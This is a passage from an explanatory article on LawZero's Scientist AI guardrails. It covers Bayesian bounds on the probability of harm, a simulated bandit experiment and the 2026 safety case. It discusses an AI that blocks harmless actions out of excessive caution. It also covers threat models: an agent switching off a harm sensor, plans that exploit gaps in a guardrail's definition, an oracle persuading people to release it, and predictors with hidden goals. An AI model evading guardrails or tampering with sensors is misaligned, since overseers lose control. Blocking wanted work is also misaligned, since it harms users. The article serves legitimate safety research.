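The weighted average is the sum of the products, 0.113. With a threshold of 0.2, a guardrail that uses the average would allow the deletion.

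The first cautious method selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. Here it selects the theory about the reports, so the estimate is 0.40 and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ the selected one, *x* the proposed action and *D* the data, then after enough observations

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D),$$

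where *H* = 1 means that harm occurs. The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

This guarantee holds only if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, and if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. It also does not specify how many observations are enough. If a database does use the folder, the estimate of 0.40 is far below the true value of 0.90, because the data do not yet favour the true theory.

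### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's observations are not independent, because what it learns affects what it does next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Their estimate is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories they keep.

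With α = 0.1, the theory about the reports needs a posterior of at least 0.095 and stays, while the one about the database needs at least 0.1 and drops out, so the estimate is 0.40. With α = 0.01, all three theories stay and the estimate is 0.90. With α = 0.2, only the theory about temporary files stays and the estimate is 0.01, even lower than the average.

The guarantee applies if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share is not expected to gain value, the chance that its price ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise investors could expect a profit by selling then. So with a probability of at least 95%,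 the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. If α is smaller than that, the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

If the three theories in the example had equal priors, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.017. All three would stay, so the guardrail would use the estimate of 0.90.

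To choose α, designers need to know how small the true theory's prior could be. If that theory took 100 bits to write down and the prior halved with each bit, its prior would be below 10⁻³⁰. The guardrail would then have to include a vast number of far-fetched theories that the data had not firmly ruled out. The proof also assumes exact posteriors, which a neural network can only approximate.

Even a correct bound limits the probability of harm only for each action. If an agent took 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 93%.

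### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent learns about the hidden list from its rewards, which also vary randomly. The game lasts up to 25 steps, but a reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends it. The actions that earn the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous.

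They ran 10,000 games for each setting, including some with a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true theory. With a strict enough threshold, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions, and the guardrail that used the average eliminated them entirely. At looser thresholds, the guardrail that used the average allowed many explosions and generally earned less than the cheating one.

The performance of the method that ranks theories depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The method based on the largest product was also extremely cautious.

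The experiment therefore shows no clear practical advantage over the average. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### The guardrail in the 2026 safety case

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument for the safety of a later design. The guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe uses the system's estimate of the average again, with a conservative threshold to allow for errors. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, $p_1$, with the probability if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. The system withholds the answer if

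$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

reaches the threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause harm. The user receives no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the difference in the formula would be about 3.7.

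This scale is much more sensitive to changes in small risks than in moderate ones. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a difference of only 0.4. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe option, which may be wrong for an agent that has already moved half of a database. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Defining harm without blocking useful work

Someone still has to define harm. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest describing it in ordinary language and treating each reading of the description as a separate theory. If one plausible reading of "do not damage the user's work" covers deleting old drafts, a cautious guardrail would take that reading into account. This could help with unclear instructions like those that Claude Code's classifier misread, but it would also block deletions that the user wanted.

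The data may also record harm incorrectly. Suppose an agent could switch off the sensor that reports damage. The theories "harm means damage" and "harm means that the sensor reports damage" make the same predictions until the sensor is switched off, so the data cannot distinguish between them. With a small enough α, a guardrail would very probably keep both theories, and could block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor if tampering is harm under the true theory.

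Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem in the 2026 paper. They write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve AI alignment by itself. They argue that the definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and not the predictor's training. But an agent searching for a plan that passes the guardrail could still find gaps in the definition. The 2024 paper lists such loopholes as an open problem.

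Excessive caution is another open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but their experiment did not test this.

### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If several predictions would each come true once published, a system with preferences could choose the one whose outcome it preferred. A partial remedy in *Superintelligent Agents* is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

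*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a system that can affect the world only through its answers but might use them to persuade people to release it. One of the paper's two designs lets the system choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action is similar, except that "allow" is unsafe when the action is harmful.

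LawZero's main defence is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and it keeps no memory between questions. The 2026 paper also gives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\cdot R.$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the result depends on their arguments that both are small.

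Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, so the guardrail has to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the example should not be taken as evidence of independence, because one misconception about mental health could cause all 10,000 mistakes. They reply that predictors with such a systematic flaw should be rare, and that training does not reward it.

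Although LawZero's argument addresses hidden goals, the bound also does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. These matter a great deal when checking a coding agent's commands, because one wrongly approved command may be enough to delete a database.

People could also turn the predictor into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly queries it about what somebody pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but that copy would share the first one's misconceptions. They also say that technical measures need support from laws and treaties.

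### Keeping up with the agent

In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. Scientist AI would therefore have to be a frontier system itself, rather than a simple checker that engineers can test thoroughly or prove correct. Under the 2026 design, it also could not start from an existing language model.

Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to reduce the need for real data. They also expect the system's estimates to get closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on short theories in specific fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models. If agents improve faster than these methods, the only guardrail available may be the short-term one, which would be built on the kind of model Scientist AI is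 meant to replace.

By late November 2026, the research listed by LawZero was mainly proposals and theory. It included an experiment in which researchers altered the internal activations of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, targeting a particular sentence. The models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. The experiment bears on whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI. LawZero also listed an overview of a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them, so Scientist AI would itself contain an actor and an assessor.

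None of this work reports a test of a trained Scientist AI guarding a real agent. The 2026 paper states requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research and says the safety case does not cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

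Bengio and colleagues propose experiments that could disprove parts of their argument. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those that meet the training objective about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove the claim, because the search might have missed them.
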